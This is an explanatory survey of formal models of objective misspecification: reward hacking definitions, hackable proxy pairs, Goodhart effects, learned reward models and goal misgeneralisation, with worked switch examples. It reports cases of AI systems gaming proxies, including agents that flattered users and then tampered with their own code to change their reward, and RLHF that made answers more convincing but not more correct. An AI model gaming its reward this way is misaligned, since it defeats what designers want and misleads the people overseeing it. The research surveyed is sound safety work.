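# Formal models of objective misspecification in AI systems

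## What it means to give an AI system an objective

An AI system's objective is a goal to reach or a score to maximize. The designer, who states the objective, wants something in the world and chooses a goal or score that ought to bring it about. An objective is misspecified when a system that pursues it as stated does something the designer did not want. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) gives a standard example from a boat-racing video game, in which the AI's boat spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track.

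In most of the formal work, the objective is a reward function, which assigns a number to each action the agent (the AI system) might take in each situation. In reinforcement learning, a branch of AI, agents learn by trial and error to collect more of this reward. Researchers who model misspecification study how pursuing this reward can go wrong, how badly, and why.

### From a wish to behaviour

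*Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) diagrams most of the steps between what a person wants and what an agent does. The person begins with expectations about which states of the world the agent should reach and which it should avoid. They also hold beliefs about the agent, such as which actions it has and what those actions do. They use these beliefs to imagine how the agent would respond to different reward functions, and choose one that seems to produce the behaviour they expect. The agent then optimises that function with the actions it really has, in the world as it really works.

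An AI system's behaviour can diverge from what people want at every step of giving it an objective. When people decide what they want, they leave out whatever they think cannot happen. In an example from Mechergui and Sreedharan, someone who thinks a robot can't jump onto the table will not bother to forbid it. Such beliefs about the agent can be wrong. Even with correct beliefs, a person still has to predict which behaviour will earn the most reward, and people handle probabilities badly and overlook possible paths. The code that specifies the reward also has bugs. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a less obvious problem called specification uncertainty, in which a designer could, given enough time, write out their own preferences as a computer program but does not know in advance which program that would be. Finally, the agent may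 optimise badly, or training may leave it with a different goal.

Researchers disagree about which step contributes most to misspecification. According to the complexity account, what people want is too intricate to state, or reward functions are too awkward a means of stating it. According to the belief-gap account, the main cause is people's false beliefs about the agent. Comparing the two accounts requires some formal tools, which a very small example can supply.

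### Two switches

Mechergui and Sreedharan give an example with three states. An agent starts in front of two switches, one leading to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one. We assume the left switch is the safe one. In their version, the agent can do nothing more once it reaches an end state. To have rewards to add up, we assume instead that it stays there forever, earning +1 for every step in the safe state and −1 for every step in the unsafe one. Pressing a switch earns nothing.

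This is a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical description of an agent acting over time. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a start state, a transition function T(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward function R(s, a), and a discount factor γ. The discount factor, here 0.9, is between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action.

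A policy, written π, gives the action the agent takes in each state, or the probability of each action. Its value is the expected sum of discounted rewards:

J(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

"Always press left" has value 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9, and "always press right" has value −9. An agent that presses left 70% of the time and right otherwise has value 0.7 × 9 − 0.3 × 9 = 3.6.

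The same numbers come out another way, on which a good deal of theory rests. The occupancy frequency x(s, a) of a policy is the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, with a visit at step t counting γᵗ instead of 1. Skalse and colleagues call it a discounted visit count. Each visit at step t adds γᵗ R(s, a) to the value. Collect these contributions by state and action instead of by time, and R(s, a) becomes a common factor:

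J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · x(s, a)

where the sum runs over all states and actions. Adding x(s, a) over the actions in a state gives x(s), the frequency of the state itself.

| Policy | x(start) | x(safe) | x(unsafe) | Value | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 1 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Left 70% of the time | 1 | 6.3 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 5.4 |
| Coin flip | 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 | 9 |
| Always right | 1 | 0 | 9 | −9 | 18 |

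The formula works like a shopping bill. The policy sets the quantities, the reward function sets the prices, and the value is the total. Changing the reward function while keeping the same MDP changes the prices but not which baskets are possible.

Not every basket is possible. The frequency of a state has to equal the discounted flow into it, plus 1 if it is the start state:

x(s) = [1 if s is the start] + γ Σ x(s′, a′) · T(s′, a′, s)

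For the safe state under the 70% policy, this gives 0.9 × (0.7 + 6.3) = 6.3, as it should. The value and these conditions are linear in x, so a computer can find the best frequencies by linear programming, a routine kind of optimisation. Dividing x(s, a) by x(s) then recovers the policy, as *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out.

The frequencies in each row of the table add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10. Many authors multiply them by 1 − γ so that they add up to 1 and behave like probabilities. Mechergui and Sreedharan describe their frequencies as lying between 0 and 1, but their printed linear program yields the unscaled ones. The difference in scale matters only when someone sets a numerical threshold on a frequency.

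The last column shows regret, which is the best achievable value minus the value the policy gets. Both are measured by the true reward, a function that theorists assume scores outcomes exactly as the designer values them. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) uses the same kind of gap for language models. A policy can have high regret without doing harm. Marklund and colleagues object that much of the theory measures performance only against the best possible, and propose comparing it with what happens if nobody deploys the agent. Here, the value is 0 if nobody touches the switches, so the 70% policy leaves the designer 3.6 better off despite its regret of 5.4.

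Suppose the designer wants the safe state but wrongly believes the right switch leads there, and so writes a reward of 10 for pressing the right switch and 0 for anything else. The agent presses right and earns the maximum stated reward of 10, but its true reward is −9, a regret of 18. If the designer had instead written a reward of +1 for every step in the safe state, the same false belief would have done no harm, because the agent plans with the real wiring and would have pressed left. This fix isn't available in Mechergui and Sreedharan's own version, where the agent takes no action after the press and so only the press can earn reward.

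### Learning the reward from people's choices

Helpfulness is hard to write down as a formula. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes what developers of language models usually do instead. They first train a model to respond to users' questions. They then collect people's choices between pairs of answers and use them to train a reward model, a network that scores answers. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score well. The resulting MDP has only one step, with the prompt as the state and the whole answer as the action.

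The stated objective is now the fitted reward model, which nobody wrote by hand and which can still differ from what people wanted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which training systems on people's ratings of their answers made evaluators more likely to accept the answers as correct, but did not make the answers correct more often.

Getting from choices back to a reward takes a model of how people choose. The standard one is noisy-rational choice, or Boltzmann rationality: better options are exponentially more likely to win, but not certain to. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write the probability that a person with reward function r picks option c from a set C as

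P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Let one answer be worth 1 and another 0. At β = 0 the person might as well toss a coin. At β = 1 they pick the better answer 73% of the time, and at β = 5 about 99.3%.

The same formula can be used in reverse to infer rewards from choices. Suppose that, before any choice is observed, answer A is equally likely to be worth 1 more or 1 less than answer B. With β = 1, observing the person choose A once raises the probability that A is better to 73%, and observing it twice raises it to 88%. With two options, the formula depends only on the difference in reward, so comparisons cannot reveal the absolute level of reward. A statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026),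 makes this point.

The model is convenient, but people do not quite fit it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues for seeking alternatives. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), standard methods hold β fixed, using a single number to represent all the noise in the feedback. But if someone errs in the same direction every time, the error is systematic rather than noise, and the fitted reward will include that error.

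Since the reward model is only a stand-in for what people want, developers also keep the language model close to where it started. They measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two policies π and π₀ in a given state is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(a) · log( π(a) / π₀(a) )

It is zero when the policies agree and grows as π shifts towards actions that are rare under π₀. Measured against a coin flip at the switches, pressing left 70% of the time has a divergence of 0.08 and always pressing left 0.69, in natural logarithms. The order matters: the divergence of the coin flip from "always left" is infinite, because the coin flip sometimes picks a switch that "always left" never does. In training, developers maximise expected reward minus λ times the KL divergence from the starting model, where λ sets how tight the leash is. (Lambert writes β for λ, which has nothing to do with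 the β of noisy-rational choice.)

*Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, when the agent's score includes a bonus for keeping its choices random, a policy's regret equals its KL divergence from the optimal policy in each state, weighted by how often the policy visits that state.

### When the objective is not at fault

An agent can perform poorly even with a correct objective if it is not capable enough to achieve it. Lambert's thermostat receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F. At the start of training, it switches the heater on and off regardless of the temperature because it has not yet learned to control it.

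A trained agent can also skilfully pursue the wrong goal, even though every reward it received in training was correct. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. In the usual example, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent learned to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

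*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that lost its skill in one test and pursued the wrong goal in another. Its task was to visit coloured spheres in a certain order, and during training a partner bot always took the correct route, so the agent earned reward by following it. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the partner with one that took a wrong route, the agent competently followed it past every obstacle and accumulated negative reward, even though it could observe its past reward and would usually have scored 0 or 1 by standing still.

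We can tell these cases apart by how the agent scored on the stated reward. The sphere agent scored badly on the reward its designers had written, so the reward was not the problem. The designer who confused the switches misspecified the objective, because the agent got a perfect score on the stated reward and the outcome was still bad.

Published papers differ on where to draw the line between misspecification and goal misgeneralisation. An objective is underspecified when several different goals fit it equally well on the training data. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, classifies underspecification as goal misgeneralisation, while *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) lists it as a frequent cause of misspecification. The two failures can also occur together. In an experiment described in the DeepMind paper, AI systems that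 could score well in training by telling users what they wanted to hear occasionally went on to tamper with their own code to change their reward.

Some formal models exclude the other failures by assumption. Mechergui and Sreedharan judge a reward function only by the policies that are optimal for it, so they leave out agents too weak to find an optimal policy. Skalse and colleagues do not assume that the agent finds the optimum, and ask whether any improvement in the stated score could make the outcome worse.

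### An old worry, seldom defined

The worry about misspecified objectives is older than reinforcement learning. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) warned that people who use a machine too fast to interrupt had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". His examples were a bottle factory that runs at maximum productivity until its unsold stock bankrupts the owner, and a war machine that learns from a war game and wins on points at the cost of national survival. In 2024, Mechergui and Sreedharan wrote that they knew of no work that clearly defined a misspecified objective or what it would take to resolve one, and that existing methods relied on an implicit definition. This slightly understates the earlier work, since Skalse and colleagues had formally defined reward hacking in 2022. But that definition compares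 the stated reward with a true one, and Mechergui and Sreedharan doubt that it makes sense to speak of a true reward at all.

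## Comparing the stated reward with a true reward

The standard model of misspecification has two reward functions: the true reward R, which the agent never sees, and a proxy reward R̃, which the agent optimises instead. Misspecification is then a relation between R and R̃, though theorists disagree about which relation. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) uses a common definition, under which a reward is misspecified whenever it ranks the agent's outputs in a different order from the true reward. The order matters more than the numbers because doubling every reward doesn't change how a reward-maximising agent behaves.

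### Hackable pairs

Skalse and colleagues apply this idea to policies. They fix an environment and a set of policies, and call R and R̃ a hackable pair if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J̃(π′) > J̃(π) and J(π′) < J(π)

where J̃ is value under the proxy and J is value under the true reward. In words, some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If no such change exists, the pair is unhackable.

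The definition does not require that the agent would ever make this change, or that π′ is the best policy for the proxy. Skalse and colleagues left these conditions out because nobody can predict the path that training takes through the possible policies. Better optimisation can suddenly produce new behaviour, and they give the example of a simulated running robot that learned to cartwheel so well that it broke the simulator.

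A pair of reward functions is unhackable if either one is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same value, or if the two are equivalent, meaning they rank all policies in the same order. A more interesting unhackable pair would meet neither condition. For example, the proxy might give equal value to a few policies that the true reward ranks differently, without reversing the order of any.

Suppose we add a third, middle switch to the example from the previous section. It leads to a waiting room, where the agent stays forever. The true reward is +1 for every step in the safe state, 0 in the waiting room and −1 in the unsafe state. The designer writes a simpler reward that gives 1 for every step in the safe state and 0 everywhere else. The discount factor is still 0.9.

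| Policy | Proxy value | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Always left (safe) | 9 | 9 |
| Always middle (waiting room) | 0 | 0 |
| Always right (unsafe) | 0 | −9 |
| Left 30% of the time, right 70% | 2.7 | −3.6 |

If the agent must always press the same switch, the pair is unhackable. The proxy scores the waiting room and the unsafe state equally, but it never reverses the true reward's ranking of any two of these policies. If the agent can choose at random, the pair is hackable, because moving from "always middle" to the gamble in the last row raises the proxy from 0 to 2.7 and lowers the true reward from 0 to −3.6. An agent that fully maximises this proxy will still always press left, as the designer wanted.

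### Why almost every proxy fails

The gamble is an instance of a general theorem about stationary policies, whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. Skalse and colleagues prove that over the set of all such policies, in any environment, two non-trivial reward functions are unhackable only if they are equivalent. A proxy that ranks even a few policies differently from the true reward is therefore either constant or hackable.

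The proof rests on the shopping-bill formula from the previous section, which makes value linear in occupancy frequency. Treat each policy as a point whose coordinates are its occupancy frequencies. With three switches, the points fill a triangle whose corners are the three "always" policies. Policies with the same true value lie on a straight line across the triangle, and policies with the same proxy value lie on another. (In larger environments, the lines become flat surfaces.)

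If the two lines through any point inside the triangle cross at an angle, they divide the surrounding area into four wedges. In one wedge, the proxy is higher and the true reward is lower than at that point, so any policy there makes the pair hackable. An unhackable pair must therefore have lines that coincide, and both rewards must increase towards the same side. Because value is linear, the lines run in the same direction everywhere, so two rewards that rank policies the same way around one point rank all policies the same way.

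The remaining step is to show that the wedge always contains a policy. Around any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, small changes in the action probabilities produce a solid patch of occupancy frequencies. One such patch is enough for the proof, so restricting the agent helps little. The theorem still holds if we consider only policies within some small margin of the best, or only those that take a single action 99% of the time in each state.

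The result reverses for a finite set of policies, which contains no open region of policy space. For any reward function, Skalse and colleagues construct a second one that forms an unhackable pair with it and is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. They gradually change the original function into its negative, which must flip the ranking of policies. Two policies must tie before they swap places, so stopping at the first tie gives a reward function that ranks some previously unequal policies as equal but reverses no pair.

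Their theorem needs a small correction. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the condition that the occupancy frequencies of the policies must not all lie on one line. The condition is needed because, in the original two-switch example, policies differ only in the probability of pressing left, and expected reward can only increase with that probability, decrease with it or stay constant. Any two reward functions that depend on the probability therefore rank the policies either in the same order or in exactly the reverse order.

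A proxy is easy to get wrong even when the set of policies is finite. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that chooses which rooms to clean in a house where the attic, bedroom and kitchen are each worth 1. Rewarding only the attic and bedroom is unhackable. Rewarding only the attic is hackable, because the attic alone then scores higher than the bedroom and kitchen together, which are worth twice as much. Rounding the rooms' values can also make a proxy hackable. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy of 1 per room is unhackable. If the kitchen is instead worth 3, the same proxy is hackable, because the kitchen is worth more than the other two rooms combined but scores lower.

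Skalse and colleagues conclude that a reward function for a narrow task will always be hackable when judged by broad human values, and that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable too. They also call their definition "arguably too strict" because it counts policies with a low proxy value and a high true value, which are mostly harmless since the agent is unlikely to find them. For example, an agent learning to wash dishes won't find a policy that solves climate change, but the existence of such a policy makes the dishwashing reward hackable under this definition.

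Nearly every proxy fails this test, so a designer can't use it to identify the dangerous ones. The three-switch proxy, for example, fails it but is safe to maximise. Later researchers have mostly studied how bad the error is and when it matters.

### Measuring against a reference policy

An agent that maximized the true reward with its sign reversed would produce terrible results, but few people would call this reward hacking, because the reversed reward was never a reasonable proxy. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that a definition of reward hacking should exclude such cases and set a threshold below which the true reward counts as too low. They use a reference policy (or "base policy", in their terms) for both purposes. This is a known way of behaving, such as ordinary human driving or a chatbot's behavior before reinforcement learning.

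Under one definition, a stated reward R̃ is a proxy only if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the state-action pairs that the reference policy visits, weighted by how often it visits them. The proxy is hackable if some policy that is optimal for it has a lower value under the true reward than the reference policy does.

One of Laidlaw and colleagues' test cases is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars drive among human drivers. The true reward is based on total commuting time and the proxy is average speed. When the autonomous cars drive roughly as people do, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. But optimising average speed led the autonomous cars to block the motorway's on-ramps. Traffic already on the motorway moved fast, while the cars stuck behind them on the ramps waited indefinitely.

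Under this definition, the three-switch proxy is no longer hackable, since its optimal policy is also optimal for the true reward. Suppose instead that the designer overrates the waiting room and assigns a reward of 0.8 to each step in the safe state, 1 in the waiting room and 0 in the unsafe state. Let the reference policy press left half the time and each of the other switches a quarter of the time, which gives it a true value of 2.25. The correlation between the stated and true rewards is 0.70, so the stated reward counts as a proxy. This proxy is hackable because its optimal policy, "always middle", has a true value of 0, which is lower than the reference policy's.

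Whether the proxy passes depends on the reference policy. If that policy had pressed each switch a third of the time, its true value would have been 0, and the same proxy would have passed.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the true reward. Let μ be the occupancy frequencies of a policy π, scaled to add up to 1, and μ₀ those of the reference policy π₀. Let σ and σ̃ be the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under μ₀. With values on the same scale (multiplied by 1 − γ),

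[J(π) − J(π₀)] / σ ≥ (1/r) · { [J̃(π) − J̃(π₀)] / σ̃ − √((1 − r²) · χ²) }

where χ² = Σ μ²/μ₀ − 1, the chi-squared divergence, measures how far π has moved from the reference policy. The bound covers only policies that never do anything the reference policy would not. It credits the policy with its gain on the proxy and subtracts a charge for straying into unfamiliar territory. The better the correlation, the smaller the charge.

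With the proxy that overrates the waiting room, suppose the agent moves from the reference policy to pressing left 60% of the time and middle 40%. Then χ² is 0.36, and the bound guarantees that the true value, on the original scale, rises by at least 0.8. It actually rises by 3.15, from 2.25 to 5.4. For "always middle", χ² is 3, and the bound only rules out a loss of more than 5.4, while the actual loss is 2.25.

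The bound suggests training the agent to maximise the proxy minus a penalty proportional to √χ². The KL penalty that language model developers use instead compares only the actions of two policies, not where those actions lead. In a simulator of diabetes care, Laidlaw and colleagues found a policy that gave only slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step but let the patient's glucose drift far outside the healthy range. The χ² penalty also grows much faster than the KL penalty for behaviour that is rare under the reference policy.

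They tested both penalties in five settings. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs; higher is better.

| Setting | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL on actions | χ² on occupancies | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
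| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomato-watering game | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In every case, optimising the proxy alone did much worse than the reference policy, and the χ² penalty did better than the KL penalty, though only slightly for the chatbot. The comparison makes both penalties look better than they would in practice, because the table reports each at the strength that worked best, and a designer who can't measure the true reward couldn't identify that strength. In the pandemic simulator, staying close to the reference policy also prevented most of the possible improvement.

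*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a method of correcting a proxy and proves that the corrected version is not hackable under this definition.

### When more optimisation starts to hurt

Laidlaw and colleagues judge a proxy by where optimizing it ends. During optimization, the true reward can also rise before it falls, a pattern researchers associate with Goodhart's law ("when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure"). *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the turning point geometrically. It treats each reward function as an arrow in the space of occupancy frequencies, discards any part that doesn't affect the ranking of policies, and measures the angle between the proxy's arrow and the true reward's. An angle of 0° means the rewards are equivalent. In the three-switch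 example, the proxy that rewards only the safe state is 30° from the true reward, and the proxy that overrates the waiting room is 41° from it.

Suppose the agent starts by pressing each switch a third of the time and then improves the 41° proxy by the steepest route.

| Point on the route | Left | Middle | Right | Proxy value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 5.4 | 0 |
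| Edge of the triangle | 44% | 56% | 0% | 8.2 | 4 |
| End | 0% | 100% | 0% | 9 | 0 |

At first the agent gains mostly by pressing the right switch less often, since that switch is bad by both measures. Once it never presses right, it has reached the edge of the triangle. The only remaining way to raise the proxy is to press middle instead of left, and this lowers the true reward.

The same thing happens in larger environments, where the possible occupancy frequencies form a solid with flat faces. If the angle is below 90° and the agent starts inside the solid, the true reward must rise until the route hits a face. The route then has to bend, and the new direction may reduce the true reward. Each bend also slows the proxy's improvement, so a slowdown is a warning sign.

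Karwowski and colleagues turn this into a stopping rule. The designer estimates θ, the largest angle that might separate the proxy from the true reward. Training stops when the proxy's gain per unit of distance in occupancy space falls below sin θ times its steepest possible rate. Beyond that point, at least one reward function within θ of the proxy would get worse. (The pseudocode printed in the paper has this inequality the wrong way round, but the theorem is correct.)

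In the example, the rate drops to 19% of the steepest rate once the agent reaches the edge. This is below the threshold of sin 41°, or 0.65, so the rule stops training there, with a true value of 4. A designer who wrongly believed that the angle was at most 10° would have used a threshold of 0.17, continued training, and lost the entire gain.

In the example, an agent that stops early still has a regret of 5, because the best possible true value is 9. Karwowski and colleagues prove an upper limit on this regret, but the limit is loose. It depends on the size of the solid, the distance travelled and the angle. When both reward functions have length 1, the limit at the edge of the triangle is about 10, while the actual regret is 3.5.

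They also ran experiments in small artificial environments, including grid worlds, cliff walks and randomly generated MDPs. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. Since they made the proxies by blending the true reward with a second random one, this figure is weak evidence of how often real designers' proxies fail. The stopping rule prevented the fall in every case, but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

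Karwowski and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton that found the same curve in language models. The true score rose and then fell as training against a reward model continued. The effect was weaker with larger reward models and more training data.

### The tail of the error

The geometric account requires a detailed description of the environment. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) uses a simpler set-up with no states or actions. Each option has a true worth G and a measured score M = G + ξ, where ξ is a random error. Someone keeps only the highest-scoring options, much as a developer might generate many answers and keep the one that a reward model scores highest. The outcome depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly large errors become rare.

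Suppose that each option has a true value between 0 and 1, and that its score is this value plus an error. Large errors follow a power law, so the chance of an error above x is proportional to 1/x³. We keep only the options that score above 3. An option worth 1 must then have an error above 2. Such errors average 3, so the options worth 1 that we keep score 4 on average. An option worth 0 must have an error above 3, and such errors average 4.5. Among the options we keep, those worth 0 therefore score higher on average than those worth 1.

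A higher cut-off makes the problem worse. An option worth 0 is 30% as likely as an option worth 1 to pass a cut-off of 3, and 90% as likely to pass a cut-off of 30. With a high enough cut-off, the selected options are no better than a random draw.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang work out several cases:

- If the errors follow an exponential distribution and worth is bounded, selection helps up to a point. After that, the correlation between score and worth among the survivors is exactly zero, and their average worth stays level. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this the weak form of Goodhart's law.
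- If worth and errors both follow normal distributions, the correlation shrinks towards zero, but extremely slowly, and harder selection keeps paying off.
- If the errors follow a power law and worth is bounded, the correlation becomes negative and further selection lowers the average worth. This is the strong form.
- If both follow power laws, the heavier tail wins. When very good options are more common than very large errors, the score becomes an excellent guide at the top.

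When errors follow a power law, a high overall correlation between the stated reward and the true reward offers little protection. Under one rule of thumb, a measure with a correlation of 0.99 can safely pick out only the top 14% of options, and picking the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995.

These results assume that the error is independent of the true worth. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that without this assumption, the average true worth of the selected options can fall without limit as selection becomes stricter. This can happen when the worst options have the heaviest error tails, even if the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of worth.

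They also simulate a recommender system whose users come to like whatever they have been shown. The measure and the goal use the same formula for satisfaction and differ only in the number for how much past content shapes the user's tastes, which the measure sets too low. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The best algorithm scored about 56,500 on the goal, while the one that scored highest on the measure scored 986 on the goal. The designer defined satisfaction correctly but misjudged how people respond to the system. In the model, this mistake and a wrong definition of satisfaction both appear as an error in the score.

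### Low error in training, high regret in use

Developers usually judge a learned reward model by its average error on data similar to its training data, but its error may be larger elsewhere. If R̃ is within ε of R for every state and action, the value of any policy differs by at most ε/(1 − γ) between the two rewards. The optimal policy under R̃ then has a regret of at most 2ε/(1 − γ) under R. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, this bound is 2.

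A small average error gives no such guarantee. Suppose developers fit a reward model to data in which the agent is in the waiting room for one step in a thousand, and otherwise in the safe or unsafe state. The model scores the safe and unsafe states correctly but gives the waiting room 2 per step instead of 0. Its mean squared error is only 0.001 × 2² = 0.004, but an agent that maximises this reward will go to the waiting room and stay there, with a regret of 9. If the waiting room made up less of the data, the error would be smaller but the regret would be the same.

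Fluri and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that low training error does not guarantee low regret. Developers measure the error in situations the old policy reached, but optimisation produces a new policy that goes wherever the reward model's scores are highest, including where those scores are badly wrong. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, a reward model that is accurate on its training distribution counts as a correlated proxy and can still be hackable.

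### Errors that do no harm

All of this work treats a difference between the proxy and the true reward as something to limit. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that some differences are harmless and a few speed up training. They study policy gradient methods, the usual way of training language models by reinforcement learning, which raise the probability of answers that score above average. In their simplest case, the model has an adjustable score for each answer y, which determines the answer's probability π(y), and training changes that score at the rate

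π(y) · [r(y) − V]

where r(y) is the answer's reward and V is the current average reward. An answer therefore gains ground quickly if it is both better than average and already likely.

Shang and colleagues use an example with one excellent answer worth 1, one mediocre answer worth 0.8 and many bad answers worth −1. Suppose the model starts with a 1% chance of giving the excellent answer, 30% the mediocre one and 69% any of the bad ones. The average reward is then −0.44, so the excellent answer's score grows at 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014 and the mediocre answer's at 0.3 × 1.24 = 0.37, about 26 times as fast. The model soon gives the mediocre answer nearly all the time and almost stops learning.

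Now suppose the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1. The average reward falls to −0.98, and only the excellent answer still gains probability, so the mediocre answer no longer slows training. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the excellent answer is rare enough at the start.

Under the same formula, some errors make little difference. A wrong score below the starting average usually does no harm unless the answer is actually the best one, because the answer won't gain probability anyway. A wrong score for a very unlikely answer also has little effect, because π(y) is tiny. This second guarantee covers only a limited amount of training, so it doesn't rule out harm from the reward model that overrated the waiting room. As training gets longer, the probability an answer can have and still be covered shrinks exponentially.

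Giving a bad answer a middling score can slow training, just as the mediocre answer does, even if the bad answer never becomes the model's most common one. Shang and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained a small language model to satisfy two constraints at once. When one constraint was much easier at the start, giving half marks for each sometimes led the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only fully correct answers led it to learn both. In other cases, half marks worked better.

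How a proxy reward ranks policies does not determine how well training on it turns out, although Skalse and colleagues built their definition on a link between the two. An error in the proxy can reverse the order of two policies and still help training, or preserve the whole order and slow training down. Whether a proxy is good depends on the starting policy and the training method as well as on the proxy and true rewards.

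The theory assumes a single prompt and exact gradients, and its practical benefit so far is modest. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each and tried to predict which reward model would work best. A measure of accuracy that excluded some of the harmless errors usually predicted this better than ordinary accuracy, but its correlation with the results stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

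### One true reward, whatever the designer believes

Every result so far compares the proxy with a true reward that nobody can observe, so experimenters have to use a stand-in. For their chatbot, Laidlaw and colleagues used a larger reward model as the true reward. They did not train on it directly because they found that, with enough optimisation, it could be hacked too. Shang and colleagues also used a reward model as the ground truth. Both experiments therefore compare one proxy with a better one.

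The model also assumes that the true reward stays the same whatever the designer believes about the agent. It evaluates both reward functions in the actual environment. When the designer who confused the two switches writes a reward of 10 for pressing the right one, the model correctly classes this as a severe error, since the proxy ranks the policies in exactly the reverse order. However, the model doesn't represent the source of the error, which was the designer's mistaken belief about the wiring rather than a fault in their values or reasoning.

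*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* presents a variant of the model that allows for false beliefs about the environment. It keeps the reward function fixed and compares two transition functions, the real one and the one an agent plans with. The pair is exploitable if some change of policy is an improvement under one and a loss under the other. If a false transition function ranks two policies in the wrong order, some false reward function does the same in the real environment, so any exploitable pair can be turned into a hackable pair of reward functions. The converse fails because some hackable pairs have no counterpart among transition functions.

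A false belief about how the world works can therefore always be mistaken for a wrong reward, at least for the two policies in question. But the two mistakes need different remedies. Someone who is wrong about how the switches are wired needs to learn the wiring, and a better account of their values would not help. Correcting the reward may also not be enough, since Mechergui and Sreedharan prove that sometimes no single reward function suits both the human's model of the agent and the agent's own model.

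## Objectives that omit or misweigh something people value

In one version of the complexity account, people value many things and a stated objective covers only some of them. Yudkowsky made the case in a 2009 essay, *Value is Fragile*. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) summarises his argument that if someone slightly changed an accurate description of human values and optimised the world for the changed version, the resulting world would have little value by the original standard.

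This argument combines two claims, that values are complex and that they are fragile, meaning that omitting one can spoil the whole result. Values could be complex without being fragile, just as a long shopping list is still useful with one item missing. They are fragile only if the agent has a reason to act against whatever the objective leaves out, and in most formal models that reason is competition for resources.

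### Contracts with gaps

Economists have studied a similar problem in contracts between employers and workers. A complete contract would specify the worker's pay for every action in every circumstance, but real contracts almost never do. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) lists the usual reasons: the parties can't think of everything, drafting takes effort, a court could not verify some of the terms, and the parties may prefer to renegotiate once they know more. Reward functions are incomplete for similar reasons. Designers overlook circumstances, run out of engineering time, want things that no known technique can reward, or plan to revise the reward later.

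Not all of these gaps come from complex values, since false beliefs about the agent can also lead designers to leave things out.

Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that when an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks, rewarding those tasks can draw effort away from the others. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, they will spend more time on test preparation and less on teaching creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. The school may do better to pay a fixed salary. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this to self-driving cars. Designers can easily reward a car for arriving quickly, but not for accommodating other drivers, so they may need to limit the reward for speed.

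AI agents also shift effort towards measured tasks, but a fixed salary works less well as a remedy for them. A teacher on a fixed salary still has their own reasons to teach, whereas an agent that cares only about reward has no reason to prefer one action to another when the reward is constant. On the other hand, an employee's interests can conflict with the employer's from the start. An AI agent's goal comes from its designer, so, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out, the conflict arises only when the stated reward differs from what the designer values.

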